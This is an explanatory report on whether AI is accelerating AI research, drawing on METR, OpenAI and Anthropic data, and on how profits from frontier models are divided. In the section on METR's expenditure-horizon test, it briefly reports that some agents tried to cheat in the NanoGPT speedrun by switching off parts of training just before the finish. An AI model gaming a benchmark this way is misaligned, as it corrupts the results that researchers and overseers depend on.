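Here *R* is the rate at which researchers find better methods, *L* is the amount of research labour, including AI's help, and *K* is the compute available for experiments. Each is a ratio to the value the old trend would have given, so it equals 1 if nothing has changed. The exponents *a* and *b* measure how much each input matters. If AI supplies all the extra labour, its share of the speed-up is *a* ln *L* / (*a* ln *L* + *b* ln *K*).

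Cotra treats labour and compute as about equally important, so both exponents are one half. For *R* to double, *L* times *K* must equal 4.

| Experiment compute, relative to the old trend | Labour needed to double *R* | AI's share of the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| × 1 | × 4 | 100% |
| × 1.3 | × 3.1 | 81% |
| × 2 | × 2 | 50% |
| × 3 | × 1.3 | 21% |

So METR's guess of 80% would fit a company whose research compute was about 30% above its old trend. If its research compute were double that trend, AI would be responsible for only half of the same speed-up. The split also depends on the exponents, which nobody has measured well for AI research.

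Cotra uses the same reasoning to estimate how much AI must be helping. A model's overall capability depends on both training compute and methods. Anthropic's training compute did not speed up, so methods must improve more than twice as fast for overall capability to grow twice as fast. If methods normally provide a share *s* of the growth, they must speed up by a factor of 1 + 1/*s*, which is 3 if *s* is one half and 2.5 if it is two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it. Because labour is only one of two equal inputs, Cotra squares this range to get a four- to ninefold increase in research labour.

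The increase would have to be even larger by now, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. A faster pace uses those up sooner, so AI must provide more and more help just to maintain it. Cotra roughly estimates the current increase at tenfold, meaning that each researcher does ten days' work in a day. That is more than a company could gain by hiring ten times as many people, since large teams spend much of their time coordinating.

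In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff also estimated that the company's latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were adding eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity.

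Others doubted much smaller claims. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was as useful as having every employee work four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. It discussed an earlier model, so it doesn't directly contradict the October polls. But anyone who finds a tenfold increase hard to believe has reason to suspect that the acceleration is smaller than METR thinks, or that extra experiments caused more of it. The calculation assumes that AI roughly doubled the pace, so it isn't evidence that it did.

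Cotra warns that the effect could compound, with better models speeding up the research that produces the next ones, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the assessment and it has little confidence in the conclusion. The pace will keep rising only if AI's help grows faster than new ideas become harder to find, and one year of faster progress is too little to tell whether that will happen.

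### What remains if only public models count

Epoch AI found the 2024 acceleration in published results, so that finding stands. There is no similar evidence of another acceleration in the following two years. On Epoch AI's index, the best public score rose from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5's 162.5 in June 2026. That is 12.5 points in ten months, or 15 a year, the same pace as after the 2024 acceleration. Given the uncertainty in Fable 5's score, the rate could be from 11 to 19 points a year.

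Time horizons don't show a clear change in 2026 either, but they are too noisy to rule one out. When Claude Opus 4.6 seemed far above the trend, Lee warned that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

Anthropic's public models improved unusually quickly after October 2025, but their scores fit a one-time jump at Mythos about as well as a lasting change in the rate of improvement. The claim that AI caused most of the acceleration has even less public support. Benchmark scores measure how good a finished model is, not how much of the research AI did, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that Anthropic removed.

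Progress may have sped up in ways that public data don't yet show. Anthropic hasn't released its strongest models, and Epoch AI's September data leave out everything released in the autumn. If Anthropic has doubled its pace and releases models of that quality, a year of such progress would put them about 14 points above its old trend, which is a large enough gap to show up on a public index.

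## Do the measured gains appear in real work?

The best public models of November 2026 have a time horizon of up to 27 hours, meaning that they finish about half of the test tasks that take a skilled person that long. In October 2026, agents (models that carry out a task step by step, using tools such as a code editor) inside OpenAI finished fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The tasks that models can complete are clearly shorter at work than in tests, but it is harder to tell whether models are also improving more slowly at work.

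### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) described how often agents succeed at the tasks OpenAI staff give them. The company sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and used an AI classifier to judge success, leaving out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. A task could count as successful even if people stepped in, which they had done at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

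In November the company published an update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which reports how often agents complete tasks on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | × 2.9 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | × 3.6 |

October's agents did better on the longer tasks than March's agents did on tasks half as long, but their success depended heavily on the kind of work. Three of the rates below come from OpenAI's summary. The other two, for technical questions and for training environments, come from an article on the Russian site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

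| Kind of work | Completed by agents on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments in which models train or take tests | 29% |
| Writing the software that runs finished models for users | 25% |

With differences this large, the overall success rate can rise without any improvement in the agents. Suppose an agent succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of software tasks. If monitoring grows from a fifth of its work to half, its overall rate rises from 36% to 52%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the rise since March may have come from changes in what researchers chose to delegate. But the September report found that staff were handing over more high-level work as the agents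 improved, which would hold the success rate down if that work is harder than other tasks of the same length.

### Is the gap really thirty-fold?

Google DeepMind published a similar chart, covering a single period, with the release of its Gemini 4 Argon model. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data from Google and OpenAI to argue that the well-known charts of AI progress badly mislead readers about real work. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

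Naam compares these figures with the 80% horizons expected from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, if the horizon doubles with every five points. The expected horizons are roughly six hours, 41 times Google's figure, and roughly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's.

These expected horizons are extrapolations, and errors in the index carry over to them. A three-point error, typical for recent models, changes a horizon by a factor of 1.5. That could turn a 33-fold gap into a 22-fold or 50-fold one, but it is too small to account for the whole gap.

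Faulty tasks, in which the request is too vague for anyone to fulfil or the agent's tools break, matter more. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent that completes 80% of the possible ones will have a measured success rate of 72%. Success in OpenAI's October data falls slowly as tasks get longer, so eight points correspond to a large difference in task length. By a rough calculation, the agent's true 80% horizon would be almost twice the measured one. Naam has already raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for such problems.

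The largest adjustment is for how well the person in the comparison knows the code. A company's estimate may assume a researcher who knows it well, whereas METR times outside contractors. In a small METR test, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than a project's maintainers. Dividing Naam's gaps by those numbers leaves a gap of about 2- to 8-fold. Naam mentions a tenfold difference of this kind and correctly replies that the gaps are much larger, but the adjustment would still remove most of a 33-fold gap. It is valid only if the companies' estimates assume an expert.

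The real gap is probably larger than the measured one, because people tend not to delegate a task when they expect the agent to fail, and the success rates leave out the tasks they do themselves. In the September data, high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. An agent assigned research tasks at random would probably do worse than one whose users choose its tasks.

### Experienced developers with and without AI

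Success rates don't show whether AI saves time, because people also spend time writing instructions and checking results. In early 2025, METR measured the effect on time in a controlled trial with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, choosing at random which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, a result that *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* also cites. They had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed it had.

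At about the same time, Kwa and colleagues measured a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The two results are compatible because a developer who has worked on a project for years needs much less time for a task than METR's testers would, and has more to lose from code that passes its tests but does not fit the rest of the project.

METR repeated the trial with newer models. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, says these models appear to speed developers up materially. However, METR no longer considers the method reliable. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to risk doing it by hand.

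For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't affect the others. Over all ten, AI saves 25% of the time. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the saving on the remaining six is only 8%. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its raw data suggest.

Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task a poor measure of productivity. A developer might need four hours to do four one-hour tasks by hand. With four agents working at once, each task might take two hours, but all four would be done in those two hours. The measured time per task would double, although the developer's output per hour had also doubled. By mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers sometimes ran at least four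 agents at once.

Without a reliable trial, companies survey their staff. OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024. These answers show that researchers value the tools highly, but they are poor evidence of the size of the speed-up, since the developers in METR's 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower.

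### Work that calls for judgment

For their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added AI research tasks whose results had to be judged by people rather than a program. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff to score. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

A score of zero doesn't show how close the models came to a useful design. The update found that models were getting better at hard-to-score tasks in general, so the failure on test design does not mean that judgment has stopped improving.

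AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a more realistic experiment from the summer of 2026. A team based at Princeton found two unpublished AI research papers, whose results no model could have seen. It gave frontier agents the papers' research questions, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

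The reviewers found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive, so ideas were not the main problem. But the agents quickly dropped those directions after trying them on poor or artificial data. When their own automated reviews found faults, they added caveats instead of changing course. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, the agents' logs show specific failures that don't depend on the reviewers' taste, such as ignoring explicit length limits. A benchmark that gives an agent one well-defined goal would not reveal most of these failures.

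OpenAI's researchers describe a similar division of labour. Its pre-training researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said their idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every main idea they named.

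### What an improvement costs

METR has also tried measuring AI research in money. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget with which an AI and a human researcher would each achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to find cheap improvements quickly and then run out of ideas, so they usually achieve more than a human for the same money below that budget, and less above it.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and estimates from an AI model to conclude that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. An agent that gains 1% for $1,000 is therefore cheaper than people. If it has to spend $10,000 to reach 1.5%, people are cheaper, at about $3,750.

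METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. At the human rate, $3,300 buys a gain of only about 1.3%. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable but that most were unoriginal. Some agents tried to cheat, such as by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

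This was a hard test, because the agents started from a program that people had already improved dozens of times. The human cost is also very uncertain. If people really needed $5,000 for each 1%, the agents would compare better for the same results. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came out too late to be included. The progress from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 suggests that the horizon is growing, but from a very low level.

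The agents in the speedrun also worked alone, whereas researchers usually direct them. A company that combines the two might gain more than it would from either separately, and OpenAI's figures are early evidence on this. The time that its agents worked for each researcher rose from half an eight-hour day in May to 5.7 such days in October. OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, while Epoch AI's own figure for the frontier since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The two indices use different tests, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out, so the difference may mean nothing. OpenAI's models have not yet visibly improved faster with the elevenfold rise in agents' working time, but it may be too early to tell, because most of the period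 since August 2025 came before that rise.

### Does the growth rate carry over?

If time horizons in real work were always a thirty-third of those in tests, they would double just as often, much as the doubling time changed little when ErnestScribbler revised the human times. The gap would only delay each milestone by about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's latest pace.

Naam accepts that exponential growth would soon make up for a constant gap, but argues that this gap is widening. Between June and October, the tasks that agents at OpenAI could handle with 80% success grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend predicts.

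OpenAI's percentages for March and October allow a rough check. We can treat each task in the two groups as 2.8 or 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of the groups' ranges. For each month, we can then draw METR's S-shaped curve through the two success rates.

| Chance of success | Task length, March | Task length, October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
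| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

On this calculation, agents improved at difficult tasks almost as fast as METR's trend, but the length of task they could complete reliably barely increased. So Naam's observation could be correct and still describe only part of the change. The last row is the least certain because it extends the curve to tasks about a tenth as long as the shorter group, so small errors in the four percentages would change it a lot. If the curve had METR's average slope of 0.6 in both months, task length would have doubled every 3.6 months at every success rate. That is METR's latest figure, though such a close match must be partly luck.

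The size of the gap also depends on the success rate. At 50% success, the October estimate of 2.2 hours is about a twelfth of the 27 hours METR reports for the best public models. The figures are for different models, but a twelvefold gap is within the 5- to 18-fold difference in speed between METR's contractors and maintainers. At that success rate, the gap between the tests and OpenAI's data may be mainly due to differences in how fast people work.

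The level of a benchmark horizon therefore does not carry over to real work, and a 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model can handle 27-hour assignments. The growth rate probably does carry over to well-defined research tasks at moderate success rates, although the evidence is seven months of data from one company whose staff chose the tasks. Growth may be several times slower for work that people must be able to hand over without checking. For open-ended research, neither the level nor the growth rate has been shown to carry over, because the agents' failures there show their current ability but not how quickly they are improving.

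## What decides who profits from a fast-improving technology?

When an agent does a day's programming for a few dollars, most of the value of that work goes to someone other than the programmer, such as the agent's developer, the maker of its chips, the business that uses it or that business's customers. Economists studied how such gains are divided long before language models existed, and found that the inventor often receives very little.

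### How the inventor of the CAT scanner lost its market

In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece asked why innovating firms often earn so little while their customers and imitators do well. A revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, includes the case of EMI, a British records and electronics company. EMI invented the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body, and introduced it in the United States in 1973.

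Hospitals needed a lot of training and servicing to use EMI's CT scanner. EMI could not provide this and was slow to realise how much it mattered. General Electric and Technicare already sold and serviced medical equipment, and they could copy the scanner's main features by examining one. By 1978 EMI had lost the lead to Technicare, which General Electric soon overtook. A 1977 US federal rule had also hurt EMI by requiring approval for expensive equipment, which shrank the market. In 1979 EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and the collapse of the scanner business drove EMI into a takeover.

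Teece explains such outcomes with three ideas. The first is appropriability, which is how much of the profit from an innovation the innovator can keep. It depends on the law and the technology. Coca-Cola can keep the formula for its syrup secret, but anyone who has read about the simplex algorithm, a method for solving planning problems, can use it. Patents often protect less than people expect, because rivals can design around them.

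To earn money from an invention, a firm also needs complementary assets, such as factories, distribution or repair services. If many suppliers offer an asset, as with the general-purpose machines that make running shoes, its owners have little bargaining power. If the asset is specialised and one firm controls it, that firm could in principle take all the profit from an invention that is easy to copy.

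The last idea is the dominant design, the version of a product that becomes standard, as the Model T did for cars. Companies compete by trying different designs until one becomes dominant, and then compete mainly on price, which makes large-scale production and distribution more important. An imitator that improves the product before then may end up owning the standard version. Teece thinks the innovator's chances are worst when the basic concept is easy to copy and prototypes are expensive.

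Teece contrasts EMI with IBM, whose 1981 personal computer used ordinary technology and standard parts. IBM's reputation and access to shops persuaded other companies to write software for the machine, which became a great success. But IBM's imitators could buy the same processor from Intel and the same operating system from Microsoft. Both suppliers eventually earned far more from the PC than IBM, which sold its PC business in 2005. Teece's theory explains this well in hindsight, but in 1986 it was hard to tell which complementary asset would be most valuable.

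### How little innovators keep on average

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators captured 2.2% of the total gain to society from their innovations. He counted only profits above the normal return on investment, and compared profits with productivity growth in nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001.

The figure combines a small initial share with a rapid loss of that share to imitators. Suppose an innovation saves society the same amount every year, and the innovator keeps a fraction *α* of the saving at first. Imitation then reduces the innovator's profit at a rate *λ* a year. If *r* is the yearly rate at which we discount future gains, the innovator's share of the total is

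*α* × *r* / (*r* + *λ*)

Nordhaus put *α* at about 7% and *λ* at about 20% a year. With a discount rate of 9%, the formula gives innovators a share of 0.07 × 0.09 / 0.29, or 2.2%. Even an innovator who kept the whole saving at first would get only 31% of the total, because the benefits to society continue after the profits fade.

The estimate is an average, so it hides the larger share that innovators keep in industries with strong protection, such as patented drugs. It also counts productivity gains that no company could have sold, such as those from public research, which lowers the innovators' estimated share. But productivity statistics miss much of the benefit of new products, so the true share may be even smaller. The estimate leaves out the high pay of inventive employees and the losses of firms that innovators displace. Even a small share can be worth a lot of money if the total gain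 is large enough.

NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* describes how Nordhaus applied this reasoning to the technology boom of the late 1990s. If productivity growth in the "new economy", about 5% of national output, had jumped from 5% to 15% a year at no cost, and companies had captured 90% of the gains, their value would have risen by about $6 trillion. That is close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If they had captured 2.2%, a proportional calculation gives a rise of only about $150 billion. To justify the share prices, investors had to assume both that progress would be rapid and that companies would keep nearly all of its benefits.

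### A price that depends on the lead

A small example shows what determines the share that one company keeps. Suppose the leading model saves a user $10 on a task, its rival saves $8, and each costs its developer $1 to run. The rival can cut its price to $1, which would leave the user $7 better off. To keep the user, the leader must offer at least as much, so it can charge at most $3. In general, the leader's highest price is

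*p* = *c* + (*v*₁ − *v*₂)

where *c* is the running cost, *v*₁ is the saving from the leading model and *v*₂ is the saving from its rival.

| Saving from leader | Saving from rival | Leader's highest price | Leader's profit per task | User keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $8 | $3 | $2 | $7 |
| $100 | $98 | $3 | $2 | $97 |
| $100 | $80 | $21 | $20 | $79 |

The leader's profit depends on the gap between the rivals, not on how fast both improve. If the savings rise from $10 and $8 to $100 and $98, the models become much more useful, but the leader's profit stays at $2, and its share of the net gain falls from 22% to 2%. If the savings rise to $100 and $80 instead, its profit is $20.

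The leader's profit depends on the gap in dollars between the two models' savings. Suppose the models start out saving $10 and $8. If both savings rise by $90, to $100 and $98, the gap stays at $2. If both grow tenfold, to $100 and $80, the gap widens to $20. Either could count as equal progress, but the leader earns more only in the second case.

A faster pace can also widen the gap between the leader and a rival if the rival's delay stays the same. With a delay of one month, the gap is $2 if savings grow by $24 a year and $4 if they grow by $48. But if the delay falls to half a month as the pace doubles, the gap stays at $2. Predicting profits therefore requires measuring how quickly rivals catch up as well as how fast the technology improves.

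The example also gives the profit on only one task. Better models may lead people to buy many more tasks, which would raise total profit even if the margin on each task stayed the same. But Epoch AI estimates that frontier training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, so at a constant margin, a developer would have to sell 3.5 times as many tasks each year as the year before to cover them.

### When the leader can charge more

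The $3 limit assumes that all users save the same amount, know how much they save and can switch models freely. It also assumes that both companies can serve everyone, and that the rival will accept any price that covers its running cost. The rival has already paid for training, so that expense doesn't affect the lowest price it will accept.

Suppose changing models costs a user the equivalent of $4 a task, because staff must rewrite instructions and check the new model's work. A leader that already has the customer can now charge up to $7. But if the customer uses the rival, the leader could not win them over even by giving its model away, because the customer would get $6 of value by switching and $7 by staying. Switching costs protect whichever company already has the customer, even if its model isn't the best. Companies may therefore sell below cost at first to attract customers whom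 they can charge more later.

A rival's limited capacity also raises prices. If users want 100 tasks a day and the rival has enough chips for only 30, the leader can charge the full $10 for the other 70. At a cost of $1 per task, that earns it a profit of $630 a day, compared with $200 for serving all 100 tasks at $3.

Scarce chips may instead enrich the companies that sell them. If higher chip prices raise both developers' running costs from $1 to $5, the most the leader can charge rises to $7, but its profit is still $2. The user keeps $3 instead of $7, and the chip suppliers receive the other $4. Teece made this point about specialised assets, and it applies however good the models are.

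Companies can also profit by being good at different things. Suppose one company's model saves programmers $10 and lawyers $8, while another's saves programmers $8 and lawyers $10. If the companies can set separate prices for the two professions, each can charge $3 to the profession its model serves better. Both make a profit even though their models are equally good on average and would get the same score on a single measure of capability.

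### Can rivals copy a language model?

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2024) apply Teece's theory to generative AI in *Old Moats for New Models*. They think patents offer developers little protection because Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, many software ideas are too abstract to patent, and the patent office is slow compared with the field. Universities also routinely teach the underlying mathematics.

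A developer's craft is harder to copy. Engineers learn through trial and error how to prepare data, choose training settings and rescue a run that is going wrong, and they write down only some of this. Azoulay and colleagues compare this know-how to early genetic engineering, which spread slowly because newcomers had to learn the techniques from the pioneers. Companies can also keep their models' weights secret. The researchers therefore judge that developers have fairly strong protection for now, but expect that protection to weaken as engineers change employers.

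Meta lost some of that protection in 2023, when someone posted the weights of its Llama model online about a week after the company had offered the model to approved researchers. Developers quickly built new models on Llama. By the end of the year, 30% of the language models introduced by start-ups and academic groups used Llama or one of its direct descendants. The Google memo leaked that spring argued that outsiders were doing with $100 what Google struggled to do with $10 million.

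The comparison left out the cost of training Llama itself, which Meta had already paid. It also exaggerated how close the open models were to the frontier. In Chatbot Arena's ratings that May, GPT-4 was 191 points ahead of Vicuna, a well-known model built on Llama, which implies that visitors would prefer GPT-4's answer about three times in four. Azoulay and colleagues note that people kept adopting the proprietary models. The leak is good evidence that outsiders can improve a model once they have its weights, but it doesn't show that they could have built one from scratch.

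### What a developer needs besides the model

Azoulay and colleagues list six complementary assets and expect a few large companies to dominate anyway, because those companies control them. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) study several of the same assets and some forces that could make them less valuable.

| Asset | How it favours large companies | What could weaken it |
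|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | It costs billions of dollars | Smaller models that learn from larger ones |
| Systems for running models | They can build models into their own browsers and apps | Users who can run models themselves |
| Safety and governance | They can afford audits and legal advice | Neutral public standards |
| Benchmarks | They can pay for new tests | Independent tests |
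| Training data | They own data or can afford licences | Public or artificial data |
| Feedback from users | More users provide more corrections | Each extra correction helps less |

Computing power is the most convincing item on the list. In early 2024, Meta planned to own 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $10 billion at retail, by the end of the year. Benchmarks are the least convincing, because outsiders design and publish many of the best-known ones.

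The advantage from feedback is also uncertain. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that lagging firms can benefit more from extra data than leading firms if its value falls quickly enough. In *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, Gans also distinguishes the markets for training data, input data and AI predictions. A company strong in one of these markets may not be strong in the others.

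Google's experience shows the limits of such assets. It had the chips, the data and billions of users, and its own researchers had invented the transformer. Yet Korinek and Vipra report that the rapid rise of language models surprised the company, which only later reached the top group. Its assets helped it recover but did not make it the first to profit from its own invention. Azoulay and colleagues also concede that the decisive asset may not be visible yet, in which case companies that did not exist in 2024 could come to dominate.

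### Why a few companies could dominate

Training a model is a large fixed cost, but running it for one more task is cheap. If training costs $1 billion and each task costs $1 to run, a company that sells 100 million tasks has an average cost of $11 per task, while one that sells 10 billion has an average cost of $1.10. The same model can write code, edit text and plan holidays, so its developer can spread the cost of training over many markets.

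Price competition can make this problem worse. Korinek and Vipra describe the market of late 2024 as close to Bertrand competition, in which companies with nearly identical products undercut one another until prices barely cover running costs. In the pricing example, a leader that makes $2 of profit per task must sell 500 million tasks to recover $1 billion of training costs. A rival that sells at $1 never recovers any of its training costs. If the rival gives up, the leader can raise its price from $3 towards $10, at least until another company enters the market.

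Low prices today are weak evidence that competition will last. Korinek and Vipra point out that many internet platforms lost money for years before a few survivors began to earn large profits. But they also note that one person's use of ChatGPT does little to make it more useful to another, whereas a social network needs other members. Rising training costs reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, but the market is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra do not claim to know whether costs or the market will grow faster.

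Korinek and Vipra identify a second force, which they call the intelligence feedback loop. A developer with better internal models can use them to build the next generation faster, so its lead may grow. METR's estimate that AI had helped to double the pace at Anthropic makes this more plausible than it was in 2024. But rivals can use any model the leader sells, so the loop favours the leader only to the extent that its private models are better than its public ones, or that it uses the models better than rivals do. Korinek and Vipra add that the lead will not grow if further improvements become harder to find too quickly.

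But concentration would not guarantee high profits. The pricing example has only two companies, and the better one earns no more than its lead is worth. Three or four developers could dominate the market and still struggle to cover their training costs if their models were nearly equal, they had spare capacity and customers could easily leave. Azoulay and colleagues make a strong case that few companies will be able to build frontier models, but a weaker case that those companies will be able to charge much for them.

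### Why the gains could spread

In September 2023, when Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft, GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models rated above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena. One of them, xAI, reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. A developer with enough money could clearly enter the market, though OpenAI still had far more users and revenue than its rivals. But investors were unusually willing to fund training during this period, so these examples don't show that newcomers could keep up if funding became scarce.

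Staff carry knowledge between companies, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. But Korinek and Vipra point out that newcomers often have to hire from the leaders and pay a premium. In March 2024, for example, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, including its co-founders, and agreed to pay the company $650 million for a licence. When staff move, the leaders lose some control over their methods, but part of the gain goes to the engineers instead of to users.

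Open-weight models spread the gains more widely, since anyone can download them. Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for open competition was a "rogue" technology giant that gave its models away to strengthen its other businesses. They had Meta in mind because it had publicly committed to open models. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could afford this because its main income comes from advertising. Azoulay and colleagues compare the strategy to Google's with Android, which gave phone makers a free operating system and helped restrain iPhone prices. However, few companies used Android's code to launch competing operating systems, and Google later tightened its control over parts of it. A free model could similarly help the businesses that build on it while discouraging other developers from training their own.

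Large technology companies are no longer the only source of such models. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* says that newcomers such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek have entered the race, and that open models have substantially lowered barriers to entry. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* cites a 2026 report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which found that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the money. By those figures, open models earn about a twelfth as much as closed models for the same amount of work. Some of the difference may be due to easier tasks, but most users of open models are probably saving money that a developer with a secure lead would have charged them.

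## How quickly do rivals match a leading model, and how fast does its price fall?

A developer can charge extra for a better model only until a rival matches it, and its profit margin depends on how far ahead the model is. Since 2023, rivals have matched one leading model after another, but by then the leaders had usually released something better. Some people in the industry had thought in 2023 that free models were about to close the gap for good.

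### The "no moat" memo and the cheap imitations

After the weights of Meta's Llama appeared online in early March 2023, outsiders needed only weeks to turn it into passable chatbots. Researchers at Stanford used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 instructions and answers, then trained a small Llama model on them. The result, Alpaca, cost less than $600. Another group trained Vicuna for about $300 on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Using GPT-4 as the judge, the group scored Vicuna's answers at about 90% of the quality of ChatGPT's.

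In early April 2023, Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, circulated a memo inside the company arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, Warren Buffett's term for an advantage that protects a company's profits for a long time (Fortune, 2023). He thought that open models were improving faster and that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. The research firm SemiAnalysis published the leaked memo on 4 May as Patel and Ahmad's *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (2023), adding that it was one employee's opinion and that the firm disagreed with it.

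Three weeks later, researchers at Berkeley published *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), which tested the imitation method by training open models on growing amounts of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models did hardly better than they had before this training. The models had learned ChatGPT's fluent, confident style, and the workers had mistaken it for ability.

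The researchers concluded that a company can protect its advantage by pre-training a powerful base model. They added that a group with an equally good base model could copy a rival's behaviour cheaply. In 2023 no open base model was good enough for that. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek later spent far more on training better ones, so the memo was wrong about what $100 could buy, though its broader claim about open models was closer to right.

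Open-weight models took 13 months to match GPT-4 on one test and 16 months on another. In April 2024, Cohere's Command R+ matched the original GPT-4 in Chatbot Arena's votes, which reflect style as well as ability. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released three months later, scored 87.3% on MMLU with five worked examples, just above GPT-4's 86.4%.

Rivals were slow to match GPT-4 by later standards, but OpenAI gained less from the delay than one might expect. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, note that OpenAI designed GPT-4's immediate successors to be cheaper and faster rather than smarter. A rival that matched GPT-4 in mid-2024 was therefore already close to the frontier.

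### Measuring the lag

To measure how far a group of models is behind, researchers compare its best score today with the history of the record. The lag on date *t* is

lag = *t* − *s*

where *s* is the last date on which the record was no higher than the group's best score on date *t*. The lag grows by one day each day until the group releases a better model, when it drops.

A rival's lag can be correctly counted from more than one date, and reports often don't say which they used. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro had raised the record to about 153.5 on 18 November. If we treat those two as successive records, Kimi lagged by five months, counting from the day the record rose above its score. Counting from the release of GPT-5, the model it had matched, the lag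 was more than eight months.

Epoch AI uses the former method and allows for errors in the scores by recalculating the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counts a rival as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of the recalculations. By this rule, open-weight models were an average of four months behind from January to May 2026, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025. If the rival's best estimate had to be strictly higher than the older model's, the lag in 2026 would be six months. The stricter rule seems a better guide to the real distance, because the average gap was 8 index points, or about seven months of progress at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year.

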